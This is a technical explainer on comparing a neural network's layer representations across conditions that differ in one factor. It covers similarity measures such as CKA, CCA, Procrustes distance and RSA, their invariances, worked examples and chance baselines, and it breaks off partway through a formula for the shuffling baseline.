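# Comparing a neural network with itself to measure how its internal representations respond to one changed factor

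## What is compared, and why a network is compared with itself

Comparing a neural network with itself is an experimental method in interpretability, the branch of machine-learning research that studies what happens inside trained networks. An experimenter changes one factor, such as the amount of noise in the input or the choice of training data, and keeps everything else the same. The experimenter then compares each layer's activity under the two conditions using a similarity measure, a function that takes two records of internal activity and returns one number for how alike they are. A widely used measure is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which scores from 0 to 1 how closely the two records match in which inputs they represent as similar. Often some layers barely change while others change a lot.

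### Layers, units and the representation matrix

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum and passes the results to the next layer. Each position in the resulting list is a unit, or neuron, and the number a unit produces for a given input is its activation. Training adjusts the weights, which are the multipliers in those sums, until the outputs fit the training data. The initial weights are random, and the training data are usually presented in random order. The random seed, the number that starts the computer's random-number generator, determines both, so two runs of the same program with different seeds end with different weights.

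To study a layer, an experimenter runs a fixed set of probe inputs through the network and records the layer's activations in a representation matrix. The matrix usually has one row per input and one column per unit, as in the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023). *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) treats each unit as its column, the list of its responses to a data set, and the layer as the space those columns span, which is the set of all their weighted sums.

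A toy case makes this concrete. Take a network with two input numbers and one hidden layer of two units. Unit 1 computes the first number minus the second, unit 2 computes their sum, and both replace negative results with zero. The output is twice unit 1 plus unit 2. Three probe inputs give:

| Probe input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
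| (2, 1) | 1 | 3 | 5 |

The two middle columns are the representation matrix of the hidden layer. In a real network, the matrix may have thousands of rows and columns, but the form is the same.

### Why accuracy does not locate a change

Accuracy is a single number for the whole network, so networks with nearly the same accuracy can have quite different internal representations. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights and reached accuracies between 58.65% and 58.84%. They then paired each first-layer unit in one network with the unit in another that correlated with it most strongly. The correlations ranged from almost 1 down to about 0.3, so some units had no close counterpart in the other network.

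Klabunde and colleagues point out that if two networks give different outputs, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer alone explains the difference. They also note that networks can give the same outputs whether or not their representations match. Even when the outputs differ, comparing them doesn't show which layer's representations differ, which the experimenter usually wants to know.

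Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of an earlier skill when a network trains on a new task. In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) trained networks on five classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and then on the other five. Accuracy on the first five classes dropped, which damage anywhere in the network could have caused. When they used CKA to compare each layer before and after the second task, they found that the layers near the input had barely changed, while those near the output had changed a lot.

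Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, found a different fault that accuracy alone had only suggested. They made a convolutional network deeper by repeating its layers. Accuracy rose when they doubled the depth but fell when they went further. At eight times the original depth, CKA showed that more than half of the network's layers had representations very similar to the last layer's. This matched the accuracy of simple classifiers trained on each layer, which stopped rising less than halfway through the network.

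*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) shows that the models with the most similar representations need not compute the most similar functions, so comparing representations is not a substitute for comparing outputs.

### Why units cannot simply be paired off

Comparing the internal representations of two networks column by column, unit 1 with unit 1 and so on, works only if unit k plays the same role in both. This condition, called unit correspondence, does not hold for separately trained networks.

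If we swap the two hidden units of the toy network and each keeps its outgoing weight, the rows of the representation matrix become (1, 1), (1, 0) and (3, 1), but the outputs are still 3, 1 and 5. A column-by-column comparison would show a large change even though the network's behavior has not changed.

Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, give the general argument in a few lines. A layer computes σ(Wz + b), where z is its input, W its weights, b a list of constants and σ a function that acts on each unit separately. Let P be a matrix that puts the units in a new order. Because σ works unit by unit, reordering the result is the same as reordering the weights and constants first:

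Pσ(Wz + b) = σ(PWz + Pb)

Replacing the next layer's weights V with VPᵀ cancels the reordering, because the transpose Pᵀ restores the old order. The new network therefore gives the same output as the old one for every input. Ainsworth and colleagues count 10³⁴⁹⁸ such reorderings for a network with three layers of 512 units, and 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹ for ResNet-50, a standard image network. For comparison, their upper estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe is 10⁸². Only the random seed determines which of these equivalent versions a training run reaches.

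Networks differ in more than the order of their units, so a good matching algorithm can't fully align them. Li and colleagues also computed the best strict one-to-one assignment between their networks, and many units were still poorly matched. They suggest that one network might spread its features for human faces over six units and another over five, leaving the sixth unit paired with something almost unrelated. In *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018) instead matched groups of units by the spaces they span. Even so, the same convolutional layers of networks with different starting weights were less similar than researchers had commonly expected.

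### From brain recordings to network layers

Neuroscientists had already faced a harder version of this problem. To test a computational model of vision against a brain, they would have to match the model's units to recorded cells or to voxels (the small volumes of tissue that a brain scan measures). To avoid this, Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, proposed computing how dissimilar the activity patterns are for every pair of stimuli, separately for each system, and then comparing the two tables of dissimilarities. Each table has one row and one column per stimulus, so the units don't have to be matched to cells or voxels. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, describe the table as a summary of which distinctions between stimuli a representation emphasizes and which it plays down.

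The toy network shows why this works. In its hidden layer, the first probe input lies at distance 1 from the second and distance 2 from the third, and the second and third are √5 apart. The swap changes none of these distances. Early work with the method compared systems that differed by much more than the order of their units. The review *Representational maps in the brain* describes how Kriegeskorte and coworkers used it to relate brain scans of humans to single-cell recordings from monkeys, with images of animate and inanimate objects as the stimuli.

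In machine learning, Raghu and colleagues used a different method in 2017, singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA). It keeps the main directions of variation in each layer, then finds weighted sums of units that correlate as strongly as possible across the two layers. On a small regression task, two networks with different seeds looked quite different when compared unit by unit, but their leading pairs of SVCCA directions were almost identical, up to a change of sign. In the same paper, Raghu and colleagues also compared a network with itself. They compared its layers at many points during training with their final state and found that layers near the input broadly settled first.

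In 2019, Kornblith and colleagues used CKA, an index from earlier work on kernel methods, to compare neural networks. They explicitly tied it to the neuroscientists' idea of comparing similarities between inputs. They also proposed a test that any measure should pass. When ten networks of identical design are trained from different starting weights, each layer of one network should be most similar to the layer at the same position in another. CKA in its simplest form matched the layers correctly 99.3% of the time, compared with 15.1% for the better of two SVCCA variants. Reordering the units leaves a CKA score unchanged, so reordering is called an invariance of CKA. Much of the difference between measures comes from which invariances they have.

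### Changing one factor at a time

A measure of this kind can compare any two networks that accept the same inputs, but interpreting the score is harder. Suppose layer 10 of one model and layer 14 of another have a CKA of 0.6. The models may differ in architecture, size, training data, training objective and seed, and any of these could have lowered the score. It is also unclear whether layer 10 should be compared with layer 14. Architecture alone can strongly affect the scores. Kornblith and colleagues found that in networks with skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, the architecture produced a grid of high and low similarities.

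A controlled comparison rules out most of these explanations. The experimenter chooses one factor and a few settings for it. Each setting, with all other factors held fixed, is a condition, and one condition serves as the reference. The architecture does not change, so each layer can be compared with the same layer in the reference condition. The probe inputs also stay the same or, if the input is the factor, each altered input is paired with its original. The experimenter then computes each layer's similarity to the reference and ranks the layers by how much their representations changed.

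Amar, Ivry and Cohen (2025), in *Probing Layer-Wise Robustness and Sensitivity of Speech Enhancement Models*, did this with MUSE, a network that removes noise from speech. They mixed 824 clean recordings with noise at 41 levels, from a signal-to-noise ratio of −10 decibels, where the noise is much louder than the voice, to 30 decibels, where it is faint. At each level, they compared the response of each of 24 layers with that layer's response to the clean recording. A straight line fitted to a layer's similarity scores gives its sensitivity slope, the change in similarity to the reference per unit change of the factor, here per decibel. In MUSE, the slopes grew with depth, and the steepest changes occurred where skip connections feed activity from early layers into later ones. The usual quality scores for enhanced speech rate only the network's output, so they could not have shown these differences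 between layers.

An experimenter can also use this design to test a rival explanation by changing one more factor. To check whether the profile was just a product of the architecture, Amar and colleagues ran the same procedure on a MUSE with random, untrained weights. The profile was nearly flat, with slopes ten to a hundred times smaller, so training had produced the pattern.

Comparing a network with itself still leaves some alternative explanations for a difference in its representations. Each layer feeds the next, so a shift in an early layer can carry through to all later ones, and the layer that shifts most may not be the one where the change began. If changing the factor requires a new training run, chance differences between runs also affect the score. The experimenter then has to know how similar two runs of the same condition are (replicate similarity) and what score two unrelated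 representations would get (chance similarity).

### Changed inputs, retraining and further training

Experiments of this kind come in three designs, which differ in what the conditions share.

When the inputs change, as in the speech study, the weights stay the same, so unit k is the same unit throughout. In the toy network, changing the third probe input from (2, 1) to (1, 2) takes unit 1 from 1 to 0 and leaves unit 2 at 3, and each unit's two values can be compared directly. Amar and colleagues depend on this correspondence. For MUSE, they build one matrix per recording, with the layer's channels (its separate feature maps) as rows and sound frequencies as columns. CKA needs the rows of its two matrices to match, and they do here because both matrices come from the same network. Across two separately trained networks, the same layout would pair channels arbitrarily.

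Retraining gives each condition its own training run from scratch. Kornblith and colleagues used it to vary the training data, training ten networks on CIFAR-10 and ten on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes. On the same test images, the early layers of the two groups were similar and the later layers were not. For the reasons already given, individual units do not correspond across networks in this design. One could try to restore the correspondence by starting every run from the same seed.

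In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) made two copies of an image network with the same starting weights, altered one copy very slightly, and trained both on the same data in the same order with all other randomness removed. Altering a single weight at the start was enough to send the copies to different solutions, separated by a loss barrier, meaning that the error rises along the straight line between their trained weights. Reordering the units of one copy to match the other did not lower the barrier at all. Kwok and colleagues cannot rule out that a better matching algorithm would lower it, though they think this unlikely. A new data set or learning rate disturbs training far more than one altered weight does, so a shared seed does not justify comparing two networks unit by unit.

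An experimenter can train a finished network further, for instance on a new task, and compare it with the original or with a copy that was trained further in a different way. The networks being compared start from the same weights, so their units correspond exactly at first, but this correspondence can weaken during training, at a rate that seems to depend on the model. In the experiments of Kwok and colleagues, small alterations did much less damage after only 0.5% of training, and fine-tuning (further training of an already trained network on a narrower task) was generally more stable still. Language models were the exception. For BERT, an early language model, the checkpoint with the most prior training gave the largest barriers on two of the fine-tuning tasks. OLMo, a larger and more recent model, also became less stable with longer prior training in some cases.

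Those results compare two siblings, so they are only indirect evidence about a network and its own past. The forgetting experiments are more direct. After training on the second task, Ramasesh and colleagues restored the upper layers' weights from before that task and left the lower layers as they were. Accuracy on the first task rose significantly. The restored layers apply a fixed weight to each input position, so they could hardly have worked if the units below had changed places. The lower layers of those image networks therefore seem to have kept their unit correspondence through the second task. An experimenter would have to check whether the same is true of a language model after long fine-tuning.

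## How the similarity measures work

Let X and Y be the representation matrices from two conditions, with one row for each of n probe inputs. The two layers may have different numbers of units. The measures differ mainly in which changes from X to Y lower the score.

### Linear CKA

Linear CKA, the simplest version, first subtracts each column's mean so that every unit's activations average zero over the probe inputs. It then multiplies each matrix by its own transpose, which gives two n-by-n Gram matrices, K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. The entry in row i and column j of a Gram matrix is the dot product of the layer's centered responses to inputs i and j. It is positive if the two inputs move the layer away from its average response in roughly the same direction, negative if they move it in roughly opposite directions, and zero if the directions are at right angles.

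The last step measures how well the tables agree. Multiply them entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the size of each table:

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖)

Here ‖K‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of K's squared entries. If we read each table as one long list of numbers, the formula gives the cosine of the angle between the two lists. CKA is 1 when one table is a positive multiple of the other and 0 when no unit in one layer correlates with any unit in the other.

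Kornblith and colleagues show that the same number comes from comparing units instead of inputs. The sum of products is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of XXᵀYYᵀ, and a trace stays the same when the first factor moves to the end. It therefore equals the trace of XᵀYYᵀX, which is the sum of the squared entries of XᵀY:

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

Apart from a constant factor, each entry of XᵀY is the covariance between one unit of X and one unit of Y. The second form often takes much less computation and memory. With 10,000 probe inputs and 512 units, a Gram matrix has 100 million entries, while XᵀY has about 262,000.

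If each layer has a single unit, the second form reduces to the squared Pearson correlation between the two units, so a correlation of 0.5 gives a CKA of 0.25. Statisticians had this generalization long before anyone applied it to neural networks. Kornblith and colleagues note that linear CKA is identical to the RV coefficient, which Robert and Escoufier published in 1976, and to Tucker's congruence coefficient of 1951.

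The formulas also show that linear CKA cannot detect certain changes. Centering removes any constant added to a unit's activations. Doubling all activations multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor. Rotating the activations means replacing X with XQ, where Q is a matrix that preserves lengths and angles. This leaves the Gram matrix unchanged, because XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ. Reflections and reorderings of the units count as rotations in this sense.

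### A two-unit example

Suppose a layer has two units, and four probe inputs give the rows (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). In the second condition, the first unit responds as before but the second unit's responses shrink to a times their original size, so Y has the rows (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, a) and (0, −a). The columns of both matrices already average zero.

XᵀY has 2 and 2a on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the numerator is 4 + 4a². XᵀX has 2 and 2 on its diagonal, and YᵀY has 2 and 2a². Their norms are √8 and 2√(1 + a⁴), which gives

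CKA = (1 + a²) / √(2(1 + a⁴))

The score is 1 at a = 1, where nothing has changed, and about 0.86 at a = 0.5. At a = 0, when the second unit no longer responds, the score is still 0.71.

In the last example, the layer loses half of its variation, but CKA falls by less than a third. In a layer with p units that vary independently and equally, silencing one of them lowers CKA to √((p − 1)/p). For 100 units that is 0.995, so a very small drop in CKA can mean that the layer has completely lost a direction.

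### Other kernels

The dot product is only one way to say how alike two responses are. A kernel is a function that gives such a likeness for any pair of inputs, and CKA works with any valid kernel. Fill K and L with kernel values, then center the rows and columns of each table by multiplying on both sides by H = I − (1/n)11ᵀ, where I is the identity matrix and 1 a column of ones. The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) is the resulting unnormalized agreement, and CKA is its normalized form:

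HSIC(K, L) = trace(KHLH) / (n − 1)²

CKA = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L))

The usual alternative to the dot product is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between two responses. Its value falls from 1 toward 0 as the responses move apart. The bandwidth σ sets how fast it falls, and with a small σ, only close pairs count. Kornblith and colleagues set σ to a fraction of the median distance, so doubling all activations doesn't change the score. The two kernels gave similar results in most of their experiments, so they mainly used the dot product, also called the linear kernel.

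RBF CKA and linear CKA can give similar results because RBF CKA approaches linear CKA as the bandwidth σ grows. *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment* (Islam, Liu and Sarkar, 2025) cites a theorem by Alvarez for this, and also shows a case where the choice of σ decides the outcome. The researchers sampled 1,000 points from a spiral and matched them to points on an S-shaped curve, so that neighbors on one shape are neighbors on the other, although the overall layouts are very different. CKA was low when σ was set to the median distance, but it detected the match when σ was smaller. Linear CKA is therefore a poor choice for an experimenter who wants to know whether a change has separated neighbors, regardless of whether it has altered the overall layout.

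### Canonical correlation analysis

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the weighted sum of X's columns and the weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate most strongly. It then finds a second pair, uncorrelated with the first, and continues until it has used every direction in the smaller layer. The correlations ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on are the canonical correlations. The score is their mean or the mean of their squares.

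In the two-unit example, CCA is 1 at a = 0.5, because multiplying Y's second column by 2 recovers X exactly. It is still 1 at a = 0.001. CCA doesn't change when an invertible linear map is applied to the activations, meaning any linear mixing and rescaling of units that another linear map can undo.

CCA and linear CKA look much more alike when we split each layer into its principal components, the independent directions along which its activations vary. Let uᵢ be the pattern over inputs of X's component i, scaled to length 1, and λᵢ the variation it carries. Let vⱼ and μⱼ be the same for Y, and let p be the smaller number of units. Kornblith and colleagues derive

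CCA = Σᵢⱼ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / p

CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / (√Σλᵢ² · √Σμⱼ²)

where the first score is the mean squared correlation and ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩ is a dot product. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) likewise describes CKA as CCA with added eigenvalue terms, the λ and μ. In CCA, a component that carries a millionth of the variance has as much say as the largest one. In CKA the large components dominate, to the point that a few of them can decide the score.

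Two variants of CCA are meant to reduce the influence of tiny components, which are often noise. SVCCA, developed by Raghu and colleagues, applies CCA only to the largest components, usually enough of them to explain 99% of the variance. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) keeps every component but takes a weighted mean of the canonical correlations instead of a plain one. Correlations whose directions overlap more with the original columns of X get more weight. Since the weights depend on X alone, swapping X and Y can change the score.

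Neither variant helps in the two-unit example. All the canonical correlations are 1, so any weighted mean of them is also 1. SVCCA drops the shrunken direction once a falls to about 0.1, but X perfectly matches the one direction left in Y, so the score is still 1.

Linear regression, which is closely related to PWCCA, fits each column of X as a weighted sum of Y's columns. The score is the share of X's variance that the fit explains. Kornblith and colleagues show that PWCCA equals this score if one squares both the correlations and the overlaps used to compute its weights.

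### When a measure forgives too much

Raghu and colleagues had a good argument for making a similarity measure invariant to every invertible linear map. Suppose a map A changes the activations from X to XA. If the next layer's weights change from W to A⁻¹W, that layer's output stays the same, since XAA⁻¹W = XW, and so the network computes the same function.

Let X and Y be the activation matrices of two equally wide layers, with one row per probe input. Suppose each layer has at least as many units as there are probe inputs, and no row of either matrix is a weighted sum of that matrix's other rows. Kornblith and colleagues proved that any similarity measure unchanged by every invertible linear map then gives X and Y the same score against any third representation Z.

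The proof is short. X has n rows and p columns, with p at least n. Add p − n independent rows at right angles to the existing ones, which turns X into a square, invertible matrix X′. Do the same with Y to get Y′. The matrix A = X′⁻¹Y′ is invertible and satisfies X′A = Y′, and the top n rows of that equation read XA = Y. So an invertible linear map turns X into Y, and a measure that is blind to such maps cannot tell them apart, whatever the two layers have learned. (Centering makes the rows sum to zero, which moves the threshold by one unit but leaves the argument intact.)

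Layers this wide are common. A convolutional layer with 96 channels on a 32-by-32 image has 98,304 units, nearly twice the number of training images in CIFAR-10, so one would need more probe inputs than the network had training examples.

Their second objection, which applies to narrow layers too, is that linear maps can affect training. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights step by step, learns first along the directions in which its inputs vary most, so stretching a direction changes what the network learns. Kornblith and colleagues also found that networks with different seeds develop similar large principal components, and a measure that equalizes all directions discards this similarity. They reject mutual information, which is unchanged by an even wider range of transformations, for a similar reason. In a fully invertible network, it has the same value for any two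 layers.

Each side is right about a different situation. Raghu and colleagues consider what the next layer could recover if it were free to adapt. When only the input changes, the next layer's weights stay fixed, so they cannot compensate for a stretched direction.

### Procrustes distance

The orthogonal Procrustes distance takes a more literal approach. It looks for the rotation Q that brings X as close as possible to Y and measures the distance that remains:

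d² = min ‖XQ − Y‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖*

The last term is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. Singular values are the factors by which the matrix stretches space along its main axes. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, center both matrices and scale each to norm 1 before computing the distance, so the squared distance lies between 0, for a perfect match, and 2.

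Kornblith and colleagues point out that Procrustes is closely related to CKA. The numerator of CKA is the sum of the squared singular values of XᵀY, while Procrustes uses the sum of the singular values themselves. In the two-unit example, the singular values are 2 and 2a. At a = 0.5, the unchanged direction counts twice as much as the shrunken one in Procrustes and four times as much in CKA, so Procrustes gives weak directions more relative weight.

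According to Klabunde and colleagues, *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) proves that d is a true distance, so the distance from A to C is never greater than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. This is useful when an experimenter compares a series of many conditions or checkpoints. The choice of Q also determines which differences the measure ignores. If Q may only reorder the units, the measure becomes permutation Procrustes, a stricter version that counts a rotation as a change if it does more than reorder the units.

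### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), the method from neuroscience, is a family of measures. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark of similarity measures, defines each one by an inner function and an outer function. The inner function compares pairs of inputs within one representation, producing a table for each representation, and the outer function compares the two tables. Kriegeskorte and colleagues used Pearson correlation between activity patterns as the inner function and Spearman's rank correlation as the outer one. Many later studies use Euclidean distance as the inner function. The choice of inner function matters because rotating the activations preserves Euclidean distances but can change the correlations between patterns.

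Spearman's correlation replaces every distance with its rank, so RSA that uses it is sensitive only to the order of the distances, as *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) observes. With few inputs, this can make RSA change abruptly. In the two-unit example, the squared distance between inputs 3 and 4 is 4a², and the squared distance between either of them and input 1 or 2 is 1 + a². RSA stays at 0.98 as long as a is above 0.58, where 4a² is larger, but drops to 0 below that, where the order flips. With hundreds of inputs, such flips average out.

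If the outer function is the cosine instead, RSA and CKA turn out to be almost the same measure. Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, shows that RSA with squared Euclidean distances equals linear CKA once one centers the distance tables. Williams leaves out the algebra, which is brief. The squared distance between inputs i and j is

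Dᵢⱼ = Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ

The first term is constant along each row of the table, and the second is constant along each column. Centering the rows and columns removes both terms and leaves −2 times the centered Gram matrix. The factor −2 appears in both tables and cancels in the cosine. The same steps work for other kernels. With the RBF kernel, they turn CKA into a centered RSA in which large distances level off, so the score depends mainly on differences among nearby inputs.

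Without centering, RSA scores come out too high because distances are never negative, so any two tables of them point in somewhat similar directions. Williams shows that for three inputs in two dimensions the uncentered score cannot fall below 1/3. The score reaches this minimum when one unit responds to the three inputs with 1, −1 and 0, and another with 1, 1 and −2. The two units are uncorrelated and CKA is 0, but their squared distances are 4, 1, 1 and 0, 9, 9, and the cosine between those lists is exactly 1/3. The equivalence does not extend to Spearman's correlation, which Williams sets aside as hard to analyze.

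### Mutual nearest neighbors

The most lenient measure in common use looks only at which inputs lie close together. For each probe input, find its k nearest neighbors in X and its k nearest neighbors in Y, and compute the fraction they share. The mean of this fraction over all inputs is the mutual nearest-neighbor score:

s = (1/nk) Σᵢ |Nₖˣ(i) ∩ Nₖʸ(i)|

Neighbor-based measures don't take the distances themselves into account, as *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) stresses. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) rank the measures by how strict they are. If two representations agree on all distances up to a common scale, which gives a CKA of 1, they also agree on the order of those distances, and therefore on every set of neighbors. The reverse doesn't hold, because a change that stretches distances unevenly but keeps their order can lower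 CKA while leaving every set of neighbors the same.

The score depends heavily on k and n. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) points out that it rises to 1 for any two representations as k approaches n. Shi and colleagues explain that if k stays fixed and the experimenter adds inputs, each input's neighbors lie closer to it, so the score tests finer detail. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), the best-known use of the measure, compared vision models with language models, obtained scores up to 0.16 out of 1, and left open whether that meant strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement.

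The two-unit example, worked out for all these measures, gives the following scores. Procrustes is a distance, so 0 means a perfect match.

| Measure | a = 0.75 | a = 0.5 | a = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCA, SVCCA and PWCCA | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Linear CKA | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| RSA, cosine, not centered | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| RSA, Spearman | 0.98 | 0 | 0 |
| Mutual nearest neighbors, k = 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
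| Squared Procrustes distance, normalized | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.45 |

### The layer-matching test

The measures disagree even on an example with four inputs and two units, so researchers need a way to choose among them. One way is a test by Kornblith and colleagues, which checks whether a measure matches each layer to its counterpart in a network with a different seed. They ran it on ten small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on ten encoders trained to translate English into German. The encoders used the Transformer, the architecture behind most language models. These encoders alternated between two kinds of sublayer, and the figures below come from the activations right after each sublayer's main operation.

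| Measure | Convolutional networks, % correct | Transformers, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4 | 94.9 |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6 | 95.3 |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9 | 89.5 |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1 | 90.8 |
| PWCCA | 11.1 | 96.1 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 | 76.0 |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 86.0 |
| RBF CKA, σ = 0.2 × median | 80.6 | 70.5 |
| RBF CKA, σ = 0.8 × median | 99.3 | 93.6 |

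On the convolutional networks, CKA matched layers far more accurately than the other measures. Normalization is essential to this result, since linear HSIC, which is linear CKA without the denominator, matched only 22.2% of layers. The widest layers in these networks had about 16,000 units, fewer than the 50,000 training images that Kornblith and colleagues used as probe inputs, so the theorem about wide layers can't fully explain CCA's failure. Much of the failure probably came from CCA giving tiny, seed-dependent components the same weight as large ones.

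The ranking changes on the Transformers, where every measure does reasonably well and CCA and PWCCA beat linear CKA. The probe set had 75,804 word pieces, far more than a layer has units, and CCA works best under that condition. Results also varied with where in the sublayer Kornblith and colleagues recorded the activations, ranging from 73.6% to 95.6% for linear CKA. The 99.3% result is therefore evidence for using CKA on convolutional image networks, but much weaker evidence for using it on language models.

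Ding and colleagues ran a similar check on five pairs of BERT models that differed in their seed. By PWCCA, layer 7 of one model was further from layer 7 of the other than from any other layer of its own model. CKA distinguished layer 7 of the other model from layers 4 and 10 of the same model. Procrustes fell between the two, distinguishing layers once they were four or five apart.

A measure does well on a test like this if the seed has little effect on its scores. The test doesn't check whether the measure detects changes that matter, so a very insensitive measure could do well. *ReSi* combines six tests, including whether scores track differences in accuracy and whether they distinguish models trained on corrupted labels. Islam and colleagues report that no measure performed best in every domain. When they reran the tests, CKA was clearly the best on language models, while neighbor-based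 variants did better on images.

### Choosing a measure for each design

The table below lists which transformations leave each score unchanged. A "yes" means the score ignores that transformation, which is helpful if the transformation is an arbitrary result of training but harmful if it is the effect under study.

| Measure | Rotation | Rescaling all activations | Constant shift | Any invertible linear map |
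|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| SVCCA | yes | yes | yes | only if it keeps the same directions |
| PWCCA | no | yes | yes | no |
| Linear CKA | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Procrustes | yes | if normalized | if centered | no |
| RSA, Euclidean and Spearman | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Mutual nearest neighbors, Euclidean | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Distance without alignment | no | no | no | no |
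| Cosine, input by input | no | yes | no | no |

The measures in the last two rows require units to correspond between X and Y, which they do when only the input changes. The experimenter can then subtract Y from X directly or take the cosine between the two responses to each input. Klabunde and colleagues remark that treating rotated representations as equivalent makes no sense when the axes already have fixed meanings. The axes have fixed meanings when the weights are fixed, because the next layer multiplies each unit by its own weight.

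Rotating the example matrix X by a quarter turn changes its rows to (0, 1), (0, −1), (−1, 0) and (1, 0). CKA between the original and rotated matrices is 1, even though every response is now at right angles to what it was and a next layer that uses only unit 1 would receive entirely different numbers. Similarly, if noise shifts every response in the same direction by the same amount, centering removes the shift entirely, though it may be the effect the experimenter wanted to find.

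Direct measures can also miss changes. When the second unit shrinks by half, the cosine for each input stays at 1, since (0, 1) and (0, 0.5) point the same way. The distance does change, and the columns show that all of the change is in unit 2. CKA changes too, because shrinking one unit alters the layer's overall shape. A distance and CKA are therefore worth computing together. If the distance is large and CKA stays near 1, the layer has mostly shifted, rotated or rescaled as a whole.

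The direct measures cannot be used on networks retrained from scratch, because the order of the units is arbitrary. It is debatable which differences besides unit order a measure should ignore. The reordering argument of Ainsworth and colleagues works because a layer applies its nonlinear function to each unit separately. A general rotation does not cancel in the same way, so CKA and ordinary Procrustes treat some layers as identical even though swapping them would change the network's output. In favor of these measures, Kornblith and colleagues argue that with the usual random starting weights, a network trained on rotated activations follows the same distribution of training paths as one trained on the originals. Permutation Procrustes ignores only the order of the units, but it understates the similarity of networks that spread the same feature over different numbers of units, as Li and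 colleagues suspected theirs did. For most retraining experiments, CKA or Procrustes is the reasonable default, and CCA is an option only when probe inputs far outnumber units.

Further training of one model falls between these cases, and the two kinds of measure are most useful together here. The squared Procrustes distance can never exceed the squared direct distance, because it is the minimum over a set of options that includes leaving X unrotated. The gap between them is the part of the movement that a rotation can explain. For the quarter turn, the direct figure is 8 and the Procrustes figure is 0, so all of the movement is rotation. For the shrunken unit, both figures are 2(1 − a)² before normalization, so rotation explains none of the movement. A growing gap during fine-tuning would show that the layer is turning away from its original axes and that unit-by-unit comparisons are becoming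 unreliable.

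## The baselines that give a score its meaning

Suppose a layer scores a CKA of 0.8 between two conditions. If the layer has 4,096 units and the experimenter used 1,000 probe inputs, two matrices of random numbers would also score 0.80. With 768 units and 10,000 inputs, random numbers would score only 0.07, so 0.8 would reflect a real resemblance, but it still wouldn't show whether the factor changed anything. If two networks trained under the same condition score 0.98 with each other, a drop to 0.8 is a large change. If they also score 0.8, the factor has had no visible effect. An experimenter therefore needs to know the chance similarity and the replicate similarity for each layer.

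### Chance similarity

Let X and Y each have n rows and d columns of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Each entry of XᵀY is a sum of n products that average zero, so its square averages n. With d² entries, ‖XᵀY‖² comes to about nd². The off-diagonal entries of XᵀX behave the same way and also contribute about nd². Its d diagonal entries are sums of n squares, so each is close to n, and together they add n²d. The product ‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖ is then about nd² + n²d, which gives

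CKA ≈ nd² / (nd² + n²d) = d / (n + d)

| Units in the layer | 1,000 inputs | 10,000 inputs | 50,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 0.43 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| 98,304 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.66 |

The last row is the size of the wide convolutional layer mentioned earlier.

These scores arise because random responses have nearly the same length and lie nearly at right angles to each other when units far outnumber inputs. Both Gram matrices are then close to diagonal, with nearly equal entries along the diagonal, so they are similar to each other.

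Units in a trained layer are correlated, so the layer varies along fewer directions than it has units, and chance similarity is usually lower than d/(n + d). Shi and colleagues give the exact average over all ways of shuffling the rows of one matrix:

average CKA after shuffling = √(PR(K) · PR(L)) / (n − 1)

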